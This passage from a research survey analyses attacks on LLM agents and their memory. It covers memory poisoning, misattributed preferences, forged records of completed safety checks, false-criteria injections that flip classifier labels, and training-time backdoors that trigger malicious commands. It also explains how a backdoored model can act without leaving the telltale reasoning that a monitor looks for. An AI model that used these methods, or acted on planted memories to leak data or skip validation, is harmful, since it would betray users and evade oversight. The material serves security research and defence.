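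When an action memory was in the model's input, the agent carried out or attempted the attacker's action in 60% to 89% of cases for related requests and 6% to 17% for unrelated ones, depending on the model. The conference abstract describes the 60% to 89% range as a share of successful injections, but the full paper counts only injected memories that the agent also retrieved.

The overall risk is the product of the three stages:

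end-to-end success = injection rate × retrieval rate × rate of use.

For GPT-5.4 and related action requests, the end-to-end success rate is 0.81 × 0.901 × 0.863, or 63%. (The injection rate was lower here than in the main test.) End-to-end success was between 60% and 66% for GPT-5.5, Gemini and Kimi, and 3% for Claude. For memories about the user, it ranged from 41% with GPT-5.4 to 74% with Gemini. With unrelated requests, the attack succeeded in at most 5% of cases. All these figures use retrieval by a manager LLM and exclude DeepSeek.

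Claude's 3% rate is low almost entirely because it refused to store the memories. It saved only three of the 100 action memories paired with related requests, then acted on all three. When the researchers put such memories in the store themselves, Claude followed 60% of them. This matches Claude's behavior in the MemPoison tests.

The researchers also estimate that embedding search would raise success on unrelated action requests to 27.5% for Gemini. This estimate is fragile because it relies on a rate of use based on only 12 retrieved memories. When the researchers put every memory in Gemini's input, success on those requests was 7%.

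The memories worked best when they looked like useful context. Models often treated a made-up illness or financial problem as a real constraint and changed their advice to suit it. Among the action memories, models used those designed to leak data most often, at rates of 44% to 67% across related and unrelated requests. An instruction to send files somewhere can look like a normal part of an office workflow, so little about it seems suspicious once it appears to come from the user.

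### When memory attributes a preference to the wrong person

*Is it my preference?* (Bu, Shen and colleagues, October 2026) describes a role-grounding attack, which exploits memory systems that store preferences without correctly identifying whose they are. Unlike sleeper memory poisoning, this attack doesn't require the attacker to invent something about the victim.

The attacker's agent publishes a post under its own name on a social platform where agents share experiences, such as Moltbook. The post quotes a conversation in which the agent's owner, labelled "user", expresses a preference for a particular weather tool. The victim's agent reads the post, and its memory system saves a note that the user prefers this tool. Because "the user" in that memory refers to the victim, the preference is recorded as the victim's.

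Bu and colleagues describe this as an error in a function ρ that maps a role label to a person. For the victim's agent a, the label normally refers to its own owner:

ρ(user) = ω(a).

Inside a quotation from the attacker's agent a*, the correct answer is ω(a*), the owner of that agent. The attack succeeds if the memory system applies the normal rule anyway.

Two features of the post encourage this mistake. It attributes the preference to the agent's owner instead of to the agent that publishes it, and it puts the preference inside a quoted conversation. With the full attack, the memory system Mem0 stored 78% of the relevant entries as the victim's own preference, with no mention of the attacker. Both features seem necessary, since removing either one reduced this to less than 5%.

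The misattribution also appears to cause the change in the agent's behavior. With A-MEM and another memory system, Hindsight, agents chose the attacker's tool in 93% to 96% of cases when the retrieved entry named the wrong person, but in only 8% to 9% when it named the right one. The researchers also asked each memory system directly whether an entry belonged to its own user or to someone else. Mem0 attributed 92% of the attacker's entries to its own user, and A-MEM and Hindsight attributed all of them that way. Since the systems made the error even when asked directly, the fault was in how they interpreted the post.

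The researchers tested five memory systems with six models on 500 requests about jobs, housing, shopping, research papers and weather. Without an attack, the agent chose each available tool about equally often. Under attack, it chose the attacker's tool 92.4% of the time on average.

A second version of the attack targets private data. The post includes another preference, such as for more accurate results, and the attacker's tool has an optional field that supposedly improves accuracy if the agent fills in sensitive information. The attack counts as successful only if the agent both chooses the tool and supplies the data, which happened 69.6% of the time on average. It succeeded less often against the two GPT-5.6 models than against the others, with rates between 18% and 66% depending on the memory system.

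Both versions require the victim's agent to read and remember the post and to have access to the attacker's tool. Any later task that the tool could perform then activates the stored preference. The experiments used a simulated platform where the victim's agent always browsed the attack posts first, so the success rates don't account for the chance that a real agent would never see them.

Bu and colleagues also ran the attack from *Hidden in Memory* on their platform. Its average success rates were lower than the role-grounding attack's, at 69% for tool choice and 48% for data leakage, but much of the gap came from A-MEM, where it rarely worked. On Mem0 it changed the choice of tool nearly as often, and with GPT-5.6 Luna it leaked data in 89% of cases, compared with 47% for the role-grounding attack. The role-grounding attack had a clearer advantage in avoiding detection. An LLM reviewer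 flagged the *Hidden in Memory* posts in all five task categories but judged the role-grounding posts harmless every time. Those posts correctly identified their publisher and stated a preference that its owner actually held.

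## How planted text corrupts the reasoning while the task stays the same

Planted text that orders the model to drop the user's task can work, but the model may refuse, and the user may notice the result. An attacker can instead leave the task alone and supply a false rule, premise or precedent for carrying it out. Liu and colleagues studied the simplest case, in which a model makes one judgement about one text. Other researchers have tried related ideas on agents that plan and call tools.

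### False criteria for a real task

Liu and colleagues designed the Criteria Attack to flip a label without changing the task instruction or directly ordering the new label. It exploits the way models often classify text: they state criteria, check the text against them and then give a label. If the text already contains criteria and a check against them, the model may build on these instead of producing its own.

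In the earlier spam example, the attacker puts the false criteria in a suffix to the email. A second LLM helps the attacker prepare the suffix in four steps.

The attacker first mines criteria by giving the second LLM a set of emails with known labels and asking why each deserves its label. The answers form one list of signs of spam and another of signs of legitimate email. Many entries repeat each other in different words, so the attacker computes their embeddings, sorts each list into 20 clusters and keeps the entry nearest the centre of each cluster. The remaining signs of spam include urgent requests for action, nonsensical phrases and an impersonal greeting.

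In the third step, the attacker looks for signs of spam that this particular spam email lacks:

M(x) = {c ∈ C_spam : g(x, c) = 0},

where x is the email, C_spam is the list of 20 criteria, and g(x, c) is 1 if the second LLM judges that the email meets criterion c and 0 if it doesn't. Such criteria are easy to find because no single sign is present in all spam. If each of the 20 appeared independently in 80% of spam emails, about 93% of spam emails would lack at least two of them.

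Finally, the attacker writes a false rationale in which an email must have two of the missing signs to count as spam, and concludes that this email is legitimate because it has neither. Each sign is common in spam, so it is reasonable to check for it, but an email can be spam without it.

In a published example, the email is an advertisement for visual identity design. The suffix states that spam must have a generic greeting and include unsolicited contact details. Gemma-3-27B, the model under attack, finds neither in the email and answers that it isn't spam. It reasons that the opening isn't a generic greeting because it isn't a phrase like "Dear Customer".

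### Results without defences

Liu and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 emails, 1,000 online comments that might be toxic, and 2,000 film reviews that might be negative, with each set split equally between the two labels. They used Qwen3-30B to prepare the suffixes. Their success rate is the share of initially correctly classified items whose label the attack flipped. The table shows the results for two target models with no defences.

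| Planted text | Qwen3-4B: comments | Reviews | Emails | Gemma-3-27B: comments | Reviews | Emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two criteria the text fails, with rationale | 89.9% | 78.2% | 92.7% | 93.7% | 93.9% | 96.1% |
| One criterion the text fails, with rationale | 86.6% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 91.9% | 93.2% | 96.1% |
| Two random criteria, with rationale | 68.5% | 42.1% | 89.7% | 70.7% | 75.5% | 89.9% |
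| Two criteria the text fails, no rationale | 61.6% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 54.8% | 58.2% | 45.5% |

A false rule with no rationale flipped 35% to 62% of the labels. Adding the rationale raised this to 78% to 96%, which means that much of the attack's strength comes from showing the model how to apply the rule. The second criterion contributed little, and one criterion worked better than two for Qwen3-4B on film reviews.

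Because the rationale ends with the wrong label, the model might just be copying it. Liu and colleagues tested this by removing the conclusion and the markers that made the rationale look like the model's own thinking. The attack's success rate on emails with Gemma-3-27B fell only from 96.1% to 92.3%. But the reduced text still stated that the email failed a requirement for spam, so the model needed only one obvious step to reach the wrong label. The text also attributed the rule to "system settings", which gave the rule the apparent authority of the developer's instruction.

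Another control replaced the suffix with meaningless filler of the same length, which flipped 30.7% of the labels. Doubling the filler made no difference, so length doesn't explain the attack's success. One likely reason for the filler's high rate is that nonsensical phrases are themselves a sign of spam, so it may have made legitimate emails look suspicious. The published rates include both spam that passed as legitimate and legitimate email that the model called spam, although a spammer wants only the first.

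The attacker doesn't need real examples from the target's inbox. Criteria mined from 1,000 LLM-generated emails gave a success rate of 97.9% on the real emails. Liu and colleagues also tested five models as both attacker and target. For every target, the success rate exceeded 80% with at least one combination of task and attacking model.

Target models tended to be more vulnerable on tasks where they were more accurate without an attack (a correlation of 0.62). The researchers suggest that models do well on easy tasks by relying on superficial cues, which an attacker can readily replace with others. The correlation is only tentative evidence, since it rests on 15 combinations of the same five models and three tasks.

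Without defences, an attacker has little reason to use the Criteria Attack, because a conventional injected instruction to give the wrong label worked on Gemma-3-27B every time in all three tasks. The Criteria Attack has an advantage against defences such as StruQ and SecAlign, which train models to ignore injected instructions.

### Whether the task really stayed the same

Liu and colleagues tested whether the model was still following its original instructions by adding a small extra demand to the trusted prompt for spam detection. One version required a greeting and a farewell, another an answer of 1 or 0, and a third a fixed data format. Gemma-3-27B met these demands 98% of the time under the Criteria Attack and 100% without it. A fourth version asked for information about the sender, which it supplied 76% of the time under attack and 69% without. Under the conventional injections, the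 model met each demand less than half the time.

This is good evidence that the model kept reading and following the trusted prompt, but weaker evidence that its "intent" was intact, because a model can format its answer correctly while ignoring what the user means by spam.

In the toxic-comment test, the trusted instruction defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or likely to drive people from a discussion, among other things. In the published example, Gemma-3-27B describes a comment as incredibly rude but labels it non-toxic because it neither attacks anyone's identity nor makes unfounded accusations. The planted criteria replaced the developer's definition. The spam instruction contains no definition, so on that task the attacker supplied the missing criteria. The explicit definition gave little protection, since the attack flipped 94% of Gemma-3-27B's labels on comments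 and 96% on emails.

The models in these tests had between 4 and 30 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial models are thought to have. Every test asked the model to choose one of two labels, and none had it work as an agent over several steps. Liu and colleagues caution that their findings may not carry over to agents or to open-ended writing.

### Retrieved records that determine which tools an agent calls

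An agent makes many decisions, and text that affects an early one can carry over into the rest. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorAgent*, represent this as

x_{t+1} = x_t ∪ {p_t, m_t, o_t},

where x_t is the agent's context at step t, p_t its latest plan, m_t what it retrieved from memory and o_t the result of its latest tool call. Everything the agent produces or reads at one step becomes input to the next. With a GPT model, triggers persisted across steps in 78% of attacks on memory, 60% of attacks on tools and 44% of attacks on planning.

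With a planted record, an attacker can use this to change how an agent carries out a task. *From Storage to Steering* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls this a memory control-flow attack. Control flow is the sequence of tools the agent calls, such as a web search and then a mapping service to recommend a restaurant. The attacker uses ordinary conversation to get the agent to save a rule or preference about tools. The agent retrieves it during a later, innocent task and either calls a tool the attacker chose or performs the steps in an unsafe order, such as transferring money before the required audit. As with MINJA, the attack works only if the attacker's conversation reaches a memory that the victim's agent uses.

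Xu and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on agents built with two popular frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex. They took 36 real tools from each framework and made a risky variant of each tool. They instructed the agent in the system prompt to prefer the safe version, and in the main test they labelled the risky tool as harmful in its description. They cleared the conversation after planting the record, so the attacker's rule could reach the next task only through memory.

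The agents called the risky tool in 91.7% to 100% of trials and broke the required order of steps in 52.8% to 69.4%. Both rates fell to zero when the researchers turned off memory retrieval. A rule planted during one kind of task also affected other kinds at least 97.2% of the time. The published rates all correspond to whole numbers out of 36, so the figures for broken order could easily be off by eight points or so, but the drop to zero is too large to be chance.

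It is less clear whose instructions the agents disobeyed. The abstract describes unintended tool use "despite explicit safe user instructions", but in the main test the preference for the safe tool came from the developer's system prompt. That prompt also told the agent to follow the user's saved preferences, strictly in one condition and loosely in another, so one developer instruction supported the planted rule and another opposed it. When Xu and colleagues separated the developer's rules from the user's in memory and told the agent to prioritise the developer's, risky calls became less frequent in five of the six combinations of model and framework. The conflict between instructions probably explains part of the original result.

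A separate test came closer to showing that memory can override the user. After the agent chose the risky tool, the researchers corrected it in the conversation and gave it more tasks. The agent returned to the risky tool in every trial, because each new task retrieved the same record, which the correction had not removed.

### Forged records of the agent's own checks

An agent's memory may hold notes on its earlier decisions as well as facts and preferences, and the agent can treat those notes as evidence of work it has already done. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* introduces FARMA (Forged Amplifying Rationale Memory Attack), which plants false records of completed safety checks among these notes so that the agent will skip those checks.

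The main example is a hospital agent that must validate patient data before importing it into a clinical database. The planted record names the source of the data and states that an earlier stage has already verified the patient identifiers, clinical values and privacy requirements, so another check is unnecessary. When a real import request arrives, the agent retrieves the record and imports the data without checking it.

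Planting a false fact has a different effect from forging a record of completed work. Suppose an attacker plants a record that a patient weighs 700 kilograms. The agent may use the wrong weight, but a routine check of clinical values could expose the error. If the attacker instead forges a record that the check has already run, the agent skips it, and any impossible value in the incoming data can get through. According to *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026), agents have this weakness because they carry no state from one step to the next, so they rely on an outside memory to know what they have done, and they trust what it contains.

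The distinction is blurry, because the claim that another system validated some data is also a claim of fact. The record looks like the agent's own reasoning mainly because the attacker imitates the style of the agent's logs and fills in the fields that identify the agent as the source and mark the entry as verified. This requires write access to the memory store, as in AgentPoison, but with MINJA's false bridging steps an attacker can sometimes get an agent to record false reasoning without such access.

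FARMA also makes the forged history look longer than it is. The attacker first plants three records and then adds ten more, one at a time. Each new record claims to be consistent with a number of earlier runs,

n = n_s + c − 1,

where n_s is the number of initial records and c counts the additions. The first addition therefore refers to three earlier runs and the tenth to 12, none of which took place. More copies give the agent more chances to retrieve one. They also agree with each other, so a defence that looks for unusual records may take them for the normal pattern, and a long precedent may persuade the agent where a single note would not.

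In 50 trials per combination, the hospital agent skipped validation every time with GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. With GPT-4o mini, a question-answering agent skipped verification in 52% of trials, and a shopping agent bought a product without comparing alternatives in 48%. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* suggests that the hospital agent was more vulnerable because it had to choose whether to import the data directly or to validate or reject it, and nothing in its input contradicted the forged record. The question-answering agent could see two relevant passages, and the shopping agent could see three product listings.

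The agents were simulated and ran on models that newer ones have since replaced. The unattacked runs also began with an empty memory, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the false claims from the effect of having any record of past imports. Starting those runs with genuine notes on successful validation would have made the comparison more demanding.

### Backdoors activated by what the agent observes

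Before these attacks on memory, researchers had trained similar behavior into models. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B for web shopping with up to 50 poisoned examples. With all 50, the "sneakers" backdoor described earlier worked in 100% of tests. The version triggered by Adidas products in the search results worked in 78%, while models without a backdoor chose Adidas in 7% to 9%. In this version, the agent's first search was normal, so the early part of its reasoning contained no sign of the backdoor.

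Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) later showed in *Malice in Agentland* that such a backdoor can need little poisoned data. A retail agent trained on about 4,000 clean examples and 100 poisoned ones sent private data to the attacker in 97% of tests that included the trigger, but with 80 poisoned examples it did so in only 1%. The researchers also planted instructions in a tool's output while a stronger "teacher" agent was using the tool to generate training data. The teacher followed the instructions, and an agent trained on its recorded actions learned to do the same. The injected text worked on that agent in 17% of tests before this training and in all of them afterwards.

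A more recent attack targets coding agents. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen models to issue a malicious command when a particular string appears in a tool result. For example, if a user asks for unfinished items in some code and the agent reads a file containing the string, it runs the attacker's command alongside the normal search and reports only the search results. On repositories outside the training data, the attack succeeded in up to 96.2% of tests, but it needed far more poisoned data than the retail backdoor. With one poisoned example for every ten clean ones, it never worked on new repositories, and the highest success rates required one for every two.

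Where the trigger appears still seems to matter. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports about 92% success when the trigger was an ordinary file path in the user's own request, but 10% when it was a rare string injected into an unrelated task. The triggers also differed in kind, so the gap can't be attributed to location alone.

Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor. The backdoors in *Malice in Agentland* mostly survived later training on clean data. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that such training sometimes erased a backdoor, sometimes left all or part of it in place, and sometimes redirected the behavior.

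### What shows that the reasoning was the cause

Changes in a model's answer, actions and reasoning trace (the text in which it explains its steps) are different kinds of evidence. Any of them can show that an attack had an effect without showing that it worked through the model's reasoning.

The Criteria Attack experiments measure changed answers, and their best evidence about reasoning comes from comparing criteria that the text fails with criteria chosen at random. If the model just copied the attacker's conclusion, it shouldn't matter whether the text failed the criteria. On film reviews, random criteria lowered the attack's success rate from 94% to 76% with Gemma-3-27B and from 78% to 42% with Qwen3-4B, so the models seem to have checked the rule to some extent. On emails, the difference was only three to six points. Because the text will also fail some random criteria, a sharper test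 would use only criteria that the text clearly meets. A model that still accepted the attacker's conclusion would then be copying it rather than checking the rule.

Changed actions are stronger evidence of harm, because a deleted file or an unvalidated import matters whatever led to it. In the memory control-flow experiments, the risky calls stopped when the agent could no longer retrieve the record, which is good evidence that the record caused them. But the agent may have simply obeyed a saved preference, without any faulty reasoning. FARMA assumes the agent skips validation because it believes validation has already happened. Its forged records, however, also describe the check as unnecessary and direct import as the established practice, so the agent could be following precedent without holding that belief. The success rates don't distinguish between these explanations.

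Mao and colleagues relied on judges who read the traces for JailAgent, but a trace can mislead in two ways. It may contain strange material that has no influence on the answer, as when the video agent speculated about an unseen tool and still chose the rake. It may also leave out what did influence the answer. Liu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models adopted an answer suggested by a hint and then wrote a plausible justification for it. When Gemma-3-27B discusses whether an email's greeting is generic, it may be working towards its answer or defending one it has already taken from the suffix.

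Hu and colleagues classify backdoors by whether they corrupt the model's reasoning steps or bypass them. In the second kind, called "associative", the trigger leads straight to the attacker's output. Both kinds can produce the same wrong answer, and a similar trace if the model writes a justification afterwards.

Researchers can learn more by changing the reasoning and seeing whether the action changes. Syros and colleagues came close to this. Their poisoned training examples normally included a sentence in which the model noted the trigger and another in which it noted that it had issued the command. When they left these sentences out, the backdoor's success rate on new repositories fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 84.1% to zero for the 9-billion-parameter one. Training on the written reasoning was therefore essential for the backdoor to work in unfamiliar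 repositories.

On tasks like those in the training data, the smaller model's success rate also fell from 85.9% to 1.6%, but the larger model still issued the command 60.9% of the time. It had learned to take the same harmful action without writing down a reason, so a monitor that looked for the telltale sentences would have caught only the first version of that model.

Even this experiment changed what the models learned rather than their reasoning as they acted. A more direct test would stop an agent partway through a task, delete or rewrite one sentence of its reasoning, and let it continue with everything else the same. For FARMA, the test would delete the sentence where the agent notes that the data have already passed validation. If the agent then ran the check, its written reasoning would have been part of the reason it skipped the check before. If it still skipped the check, the forged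 record must have influenced it in some other way.

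## How often the attacks succeed across models, tasks and memory systems

Published success rates for attacks on agent memory range from 0% to 100%, partly because the agents differ and partly because researchers count different events.

As in the *Hidden in Memory* experiments, the overall success rate is the product of three rates: how often the agent stores a planted record, how often it retrieves what it stored, and how often it acts on what it retrieved. Suppose a hospital's assistant stores the attacker's text in 90% of attempts, later retrieves 80% of what it stored, and acts on half of what it retrieved. The overall rate is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 36%. If the assistant acts on only 5% of what it retrieves and the first two rates stay the same, the overall rate drops to 3.6%. The product cannot exceed its smallest factor, so even a 98% storage rate is very weak evidence of harm unless the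 other two rates are known.

Failures divide up in the same way. With w, r and u for the three rates,

(1 − w) + w(1 − r) + wr(1 − u) = 1 − wru.

In the example, 10% of attempts fail at writing, 18% at retrieval and 36% at use, for a total of 64%. PipePoison, the attack in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, uses these three terms as its losses, calculating them from test-run scores instead of true probabilities. The attacker runs each draft of the planted text through a local copy of an agent, finds the largest term, and revises the text to reduce it.

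Tailoring the planted text to one stage can make the attack less successful at another. In a preliminary test with four earlier attacks and four memory systems, rewording the text to make it easier to retrieve lowered the write rate from 59.4% to 47.3%. The memory systems' rewriting then lowered the retrieval rate from 93.1% to 77.9%, because it removed some of the wording that the attacker had added for the retriever.

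### What counts as success

Researchers use "retrieval success" and "attack success" for different events. The table includes MPBench, Dash and colleagues' benchmark for memory poisoning.

| Study | Retrieval success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | Every retrieved record was planted | The attack had its final harmful effect |
| JailAgent | The agent retrieved poisoned data | The agent took disturbed actions, even if its answer was correct |
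| MINJA | — | The agent produced the intended false reasoning for the victim's question |
| MPBench | A stored instruction influenced a later response | The agent wrote the instruction to memory |
| *MemoryDojo* | Some planted content reached the agent's input in a later task | The agent did what the attacker wanted in the session where it read the text |
| PipePoison | A memory derived from the text was among the top five | Later behavior met the attacker's aim |

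The reported retrieval rate can vary greatly with how a study defines success. Suppose an agent retrieves four records, each with an independent 80% chance of being a planted one. Under the definition Chen and colleagues use for AgentPoison, all four must be planted, so the retrieval rate would be 41%. A study that required only one planted record would report 99.8% for the same agent.

Rates within a single paper aren't always consistent either. With Llama 3 and one type of retriever, AgentPoison's retrieval success on StrategyQA was 58.4%, and the agent took the target action in 22.5% of those cases. Multiplying the two gives 13.1%, but the paper reports an end-to-end success rate of 72.3%.

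The definitions explain this, because the target action on StrategyQA is a particular remark about the trigger in the agent's reasoning, while end-to-end success means a wrong or unhelpful answer. An agent can answer wrongly without making the remark, or after retrieving a mixture of planted and legitimate records. It can also answer wrongly for reasons unrelated to the attack. This agent got only 47.5% of the questions right without an attack, and the definition in the appendix doesn't exclude ordinary mistakes. If the other 52.5% all count as end-to-end successes, the attack added about 20 percentage points.

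Another row of the same results supports this reading. With Llama 3 and the other type of retriever, BadChain achieved 1.2% retrieval success and never produced the target action, but its end-to-end rate was 45.1%, close to the unattacked agent's error rate of 49%. The evidence isn't conclusive, because AutoDAN's end-to-end rate in that setting was only 22.7%, well below that error rate.

EHRAgent showed a similar gap with Llama 3. Retrieval success was 100% and the target action rate was 21.5%, but 65.6% of tests ended in a command to delete data. Ordinary mistakes can't explain this, because deleting data is hardly a normal error when answering a question about patients. The agent evidently could issue the harmful command without first writing the sentence that the researchers were looking for.

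Results for the same attack can also vary widely between studies. Dong and colleagues reported an average success rate of 76.8% for MINJA. In the PipePoison experiments, an adapted version averaged 48.2% when it had to enter through external content and compete with 1,000 benign memories. Its memories ranked in the top five for retrieval 87.6% of the time, whereas Gowda measured a retrieval rate of 14% for another version in a store of similar size.

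Success rates may not be comparable even within one experiment. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) tested three attack goals on coding agents. They put the text for each goal in a different memory file, choosing the file where such an instruction would look most natural. They warn against comparing the resulting success rates because each depends on both the goal and the file.

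### Two agents with the same model

Dash and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 50.46% on MPBench, based on 34.25% for OpenClaw and 66.67% for HERMES. The rate measures only whether the agents wrote the attacker's instruction to memory.

MPBench has 3,240 attack cases in seven areas, such as email, web browsing and running code. In each case, the agent does a task that exposes it to the attacker's text. An LLM judge then checks whether the attacker's instruction is in memory, and a related request in a new session is used to test whether the agent retrieves it. The cases cover four ways text gets into memory: an explicit command to save something, a standing policy to save useful information, a summary the agent writes when its context fills up, and a reusable skill it derives from a finished task.

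In the table, "used" is the share of written instructions that influenced the later session. Each overall figure is the product of the two published rates.

| Attack | OpenClaw: written | Used | Overall | HERMES: written | Used | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.3% | 44.2% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 86.3% | 36.8% |
| Command that waits for the user to agree | 67.9% | 13.8% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 92.8% | 70.5% |
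| Claim repeated until a summary includes it | 45.1% | 11.3% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 69.9% | 59.5% |
| False fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 42.1% | 27.2% |
| False record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% | 26.0% |
| Poisoned skill | — | — | — | 58.3% | 61.7% | 36.0% |
| Average | 34.3% | 17.4% | 5.3% | 66.7% | 64.7% | 42.7% |

The planted instruction influenced a later session in about 5% of attempts on OpenClaw and 43% on HERMES. On OpenClaw, the command that depended on the user agreeing got into memory almost four times as often as the explicit command, but the two commands' overall rates were nearly equal.

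Both agents ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the gap must come from the software around it. Besides loading its memory automatically, HERMES has a more permissive policy on what to save and summarizes sooner. Dash and colleagues conclude that the features that help an agent remember also make it easier to poison. Two agents are a small sample for a general rule. In the email, Slack and web cases, the tests also gave the agents the attacker's text in a block labeled as untrusted data instead of having them fetch it with a tool, so a real agent might be more likely to accept it.

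### Five memory systems over many sessions

*MemoryDojo* (November 2026) keeps the agent the same and changes its memory system. Each of its 155 test sequences has 3 to 60 tasks, which the agent performs in separate sessions with a shared memory. The attacker's text appears once, in a tool result during the first task. The attacker might want the agent to email a certain address, transfer $10 to a certain account or recommend a certain hotel.

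The researchers first used plain versions of the text, then had GPT-5.6 Sol revise them over several rounds, using a description of the memory system and feedback from practice runs on a separate set of tasks. The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna on sequences from a single area, such as banking. Results for the plain text are before the arrow, and results for the revised text are after it.

| Memory system | Text stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Acted on once retrieved | Later tasks affected | Sequences affected at least once |
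|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9 → 97.9% | 89.8 → 93.4% | 23.4 → 47.1% | 21.0 → 44.0% | 45.7 → 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4 → 100% | 33.4 → 30.6% | 23.2 → 30.4% | 7.8 → 9.3% | 24.7 → 30.1% |
| Letta | 98.9 → 95.7% | 64.9 → 72.2% | 23.6 → 64.1% | 15.3 → 46.3% | 16.7 → 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 60.8 → 77.4% | 56.7 → 71.7% | 13.9 → 29.3% | 7.9 → 21.0% | 14.5 → 39.8% |
| Memora | 97.9 → 98.9% | 86.2 → 92.8% | 23.7 → 32.1% | 20.4 → 29.8% | 38.7 → 66.7% |

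(The retrieval rate covers all later tasks, including those in sequences where the system never stored the text. Multiplying by the storage rate again would count those failures twice.)

Four of the five systems stored almost everything, so what a system retrieves is a better indicator of its safety than what it stores. Graphiti keeps whole sessions but returns short facts about how things are related. In one banking test, it had stored the attacker's text word for word, but the facts it returned did not include that text. A-MEM returns notes that can include much of the original session, and Memora can retrieve the full episode through its links.

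Revising the text helped mostly by making agents more likely to act on it once they retrieved it. With Letta, retrieval rose by only seven percentage points, but the share of retrieved text that the agent acted on rose from 24% to 64%.

The three stages can also form a loop, because an agent that acts on planted text may save a fresh copy in its record of that session and then retrieve it in another. With the plain text, 18% to 40% of the retrievals included a copy made after the first session, depending on the memory system, compared with 37% to 63% for the revised text. *MemoryDojo* suggests that several matching memories make the instruction look like an established rule.

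Other studies partly agree about which designs are vulnerable. The *MemPoison* benchmark compares three simple kinds of memory store. The most vulnerable keeps text in intact chunks, the next keeps summarized notes, and the least vulnerable breaks text into separate facts. This ranking fits the low attack success rates for Graphiti and Mem0 in *MemoryDojo*.

*MemoryDojo* found A-MEM more vulnerable than Mem0, but Piehl, Xi and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite in *ER-MIA*. They planted false versions of legitimate memories in both systems and measured how much worse the answers to questions about long conversations became. They scored the answers with F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. With Llama 3.2 3B, planted memories claiming that no information existed on a subject lowered F1 by 13.9% for A-MEM and 72.9% for Mem0.

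The attackers' different aims probably account for some of the conflict. A system that extracts short facts may discard an instruction to send money but is likely to save a false statement. Aims can't explain all of it, since planted instructions to deny all knowledge of a subject did almost as much damage to Mem0 as false statements did, lowering F1 by 71.5%. Piehl and colleagues also planted far more memories. At least one planted memory was among the ten retrieved for over 98% of questions in the Mem0 tests that report this figure. They also gave the two systems different embedding models, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of memory design alone.

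The gap between A-MEM and Mem0 almost disappeared when each question had a false memory written specifically for it. F1 then fell by 40.2% with A-MEM and 44.1% with Mem0. No memory system in these studies is safest against every kind of attack, so a developer who relies on a single benchmark could easily choose the wrong one.

### Honest records and related tasks

An agent used for months has far more in its memory than one in a typical experiment. To test the effect of this, *MemoryDojo* filled the memory with about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation (about 500 messages) before the attack. These sequences mix tasks from all four areas and use the revised text. The figures before the arrows are for an initially empty memory, and those after are for a filled one.

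| Memory system | Retrieved in later tasks | Later tasks affected | Sequences affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70.0 → 38.0% | 8.2 → 4.7% | 46.8 → 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 13.2 → 5.3% | 2.7 → 1.5% | 25.0 → 12.9% |
| Letta | 55.7 → 7.9% | 14.3 → 0% | 37.9 → 0% |
| Mem0 | 38.0 → 19.4% | 6.4 → 2.6% | 32.3 → 21.8% |
| Memora | 74.4 → 44.2% | 8.4 → 5.3% | 60.5 → 45.2% |

Letta had been the most vulnerable system per task, but the attack failed in all 124 runs with a full memory. *MemoryDojo* suggests that the planted text no longer reached the memory block Letta always loads because existing memories affect what Letta promotes to it.

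The attack's measured success in Memora depends heavily on the unit counted. It affected 5.3% of later tasks but 45.2% of sequences. The sequence rate is more relevant when an attacker wants a single bank transfer, while the task rate is more relevant when the aim is to influence every recommendation.

A planted record also works best on tasks like the one it was made for. In the mixed sequences without prior conversation, it affected 11% to 38% of tasks in the attacker's chosen area, depending on the memory system, and 0% to 6% of tasks elsewhere. The agent retrieved the record less often for other tasks, but the bigger change was that it seldom acted on the record after retrieving it.

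This helps explain why a large memory did so little to stop PipePoison. When the number of honest memories rose from 100 to 3,000, the attack's success rate fell but remained between 59% and 69%. Every test request in that study was on the attacker's target subject. The attacker had also prepared the text against a local store of 1,000 honest memories on the same subject, so the text was designed to work despite competition from similar records.

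Two other conditions made more difference. PipePoison's success rate fell from 67–73% to 34–39% when the agent retrieved one memory instead of five. It fell from 71–76% to 47–52% when the tool that delivered the attacker's text returned ten items instead of one, mainly because the memory system was less likely to save the attacker's text.

### Seven attacks under the same conditions

The PipePoison study (September 2026) is the broadest direct comparison of attacks. It uses 300 tasks derived from three tests of conversational memory, and it covers all 12 combinations of three agent frameworks and four memory systems, each running GPT-5.4. The attacker's text arrives as one of three items in a tool result, and the memory already holds 1,000 legitimate records, including the correct answers. The table gives averages over the 12 combinations.

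| Attack | Attacker's aim survives writing | Derived memory in top five | Later behavior meets the aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| PipePoison | 76.1% | 94.2% | 73.4% |
| MemMorph | 63.0% | 85.8% | 54.3% |
| MINJA (adapted) | 58.3% | 87.6% | 48.2% |
| Sleeper | 40.6% | 80.5% | 35.7% |
| GhostWriter | 41.8% | 75.8% | 32.0% |
| ER-MIA (adapted) | 38.0% | 71.2% | 29.0% |
| ZombieAgent | 23.1% | 61.4% | 18.7% |

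Without an attack, the agents met the attacker's aim 0.35% of the time, so ordinary behavior explains almost none of the attacks' success. The PipePoison paper, the source of this comparison, adapted two of the rival attacks to a setting they weren't designed for, which may favor its own method.

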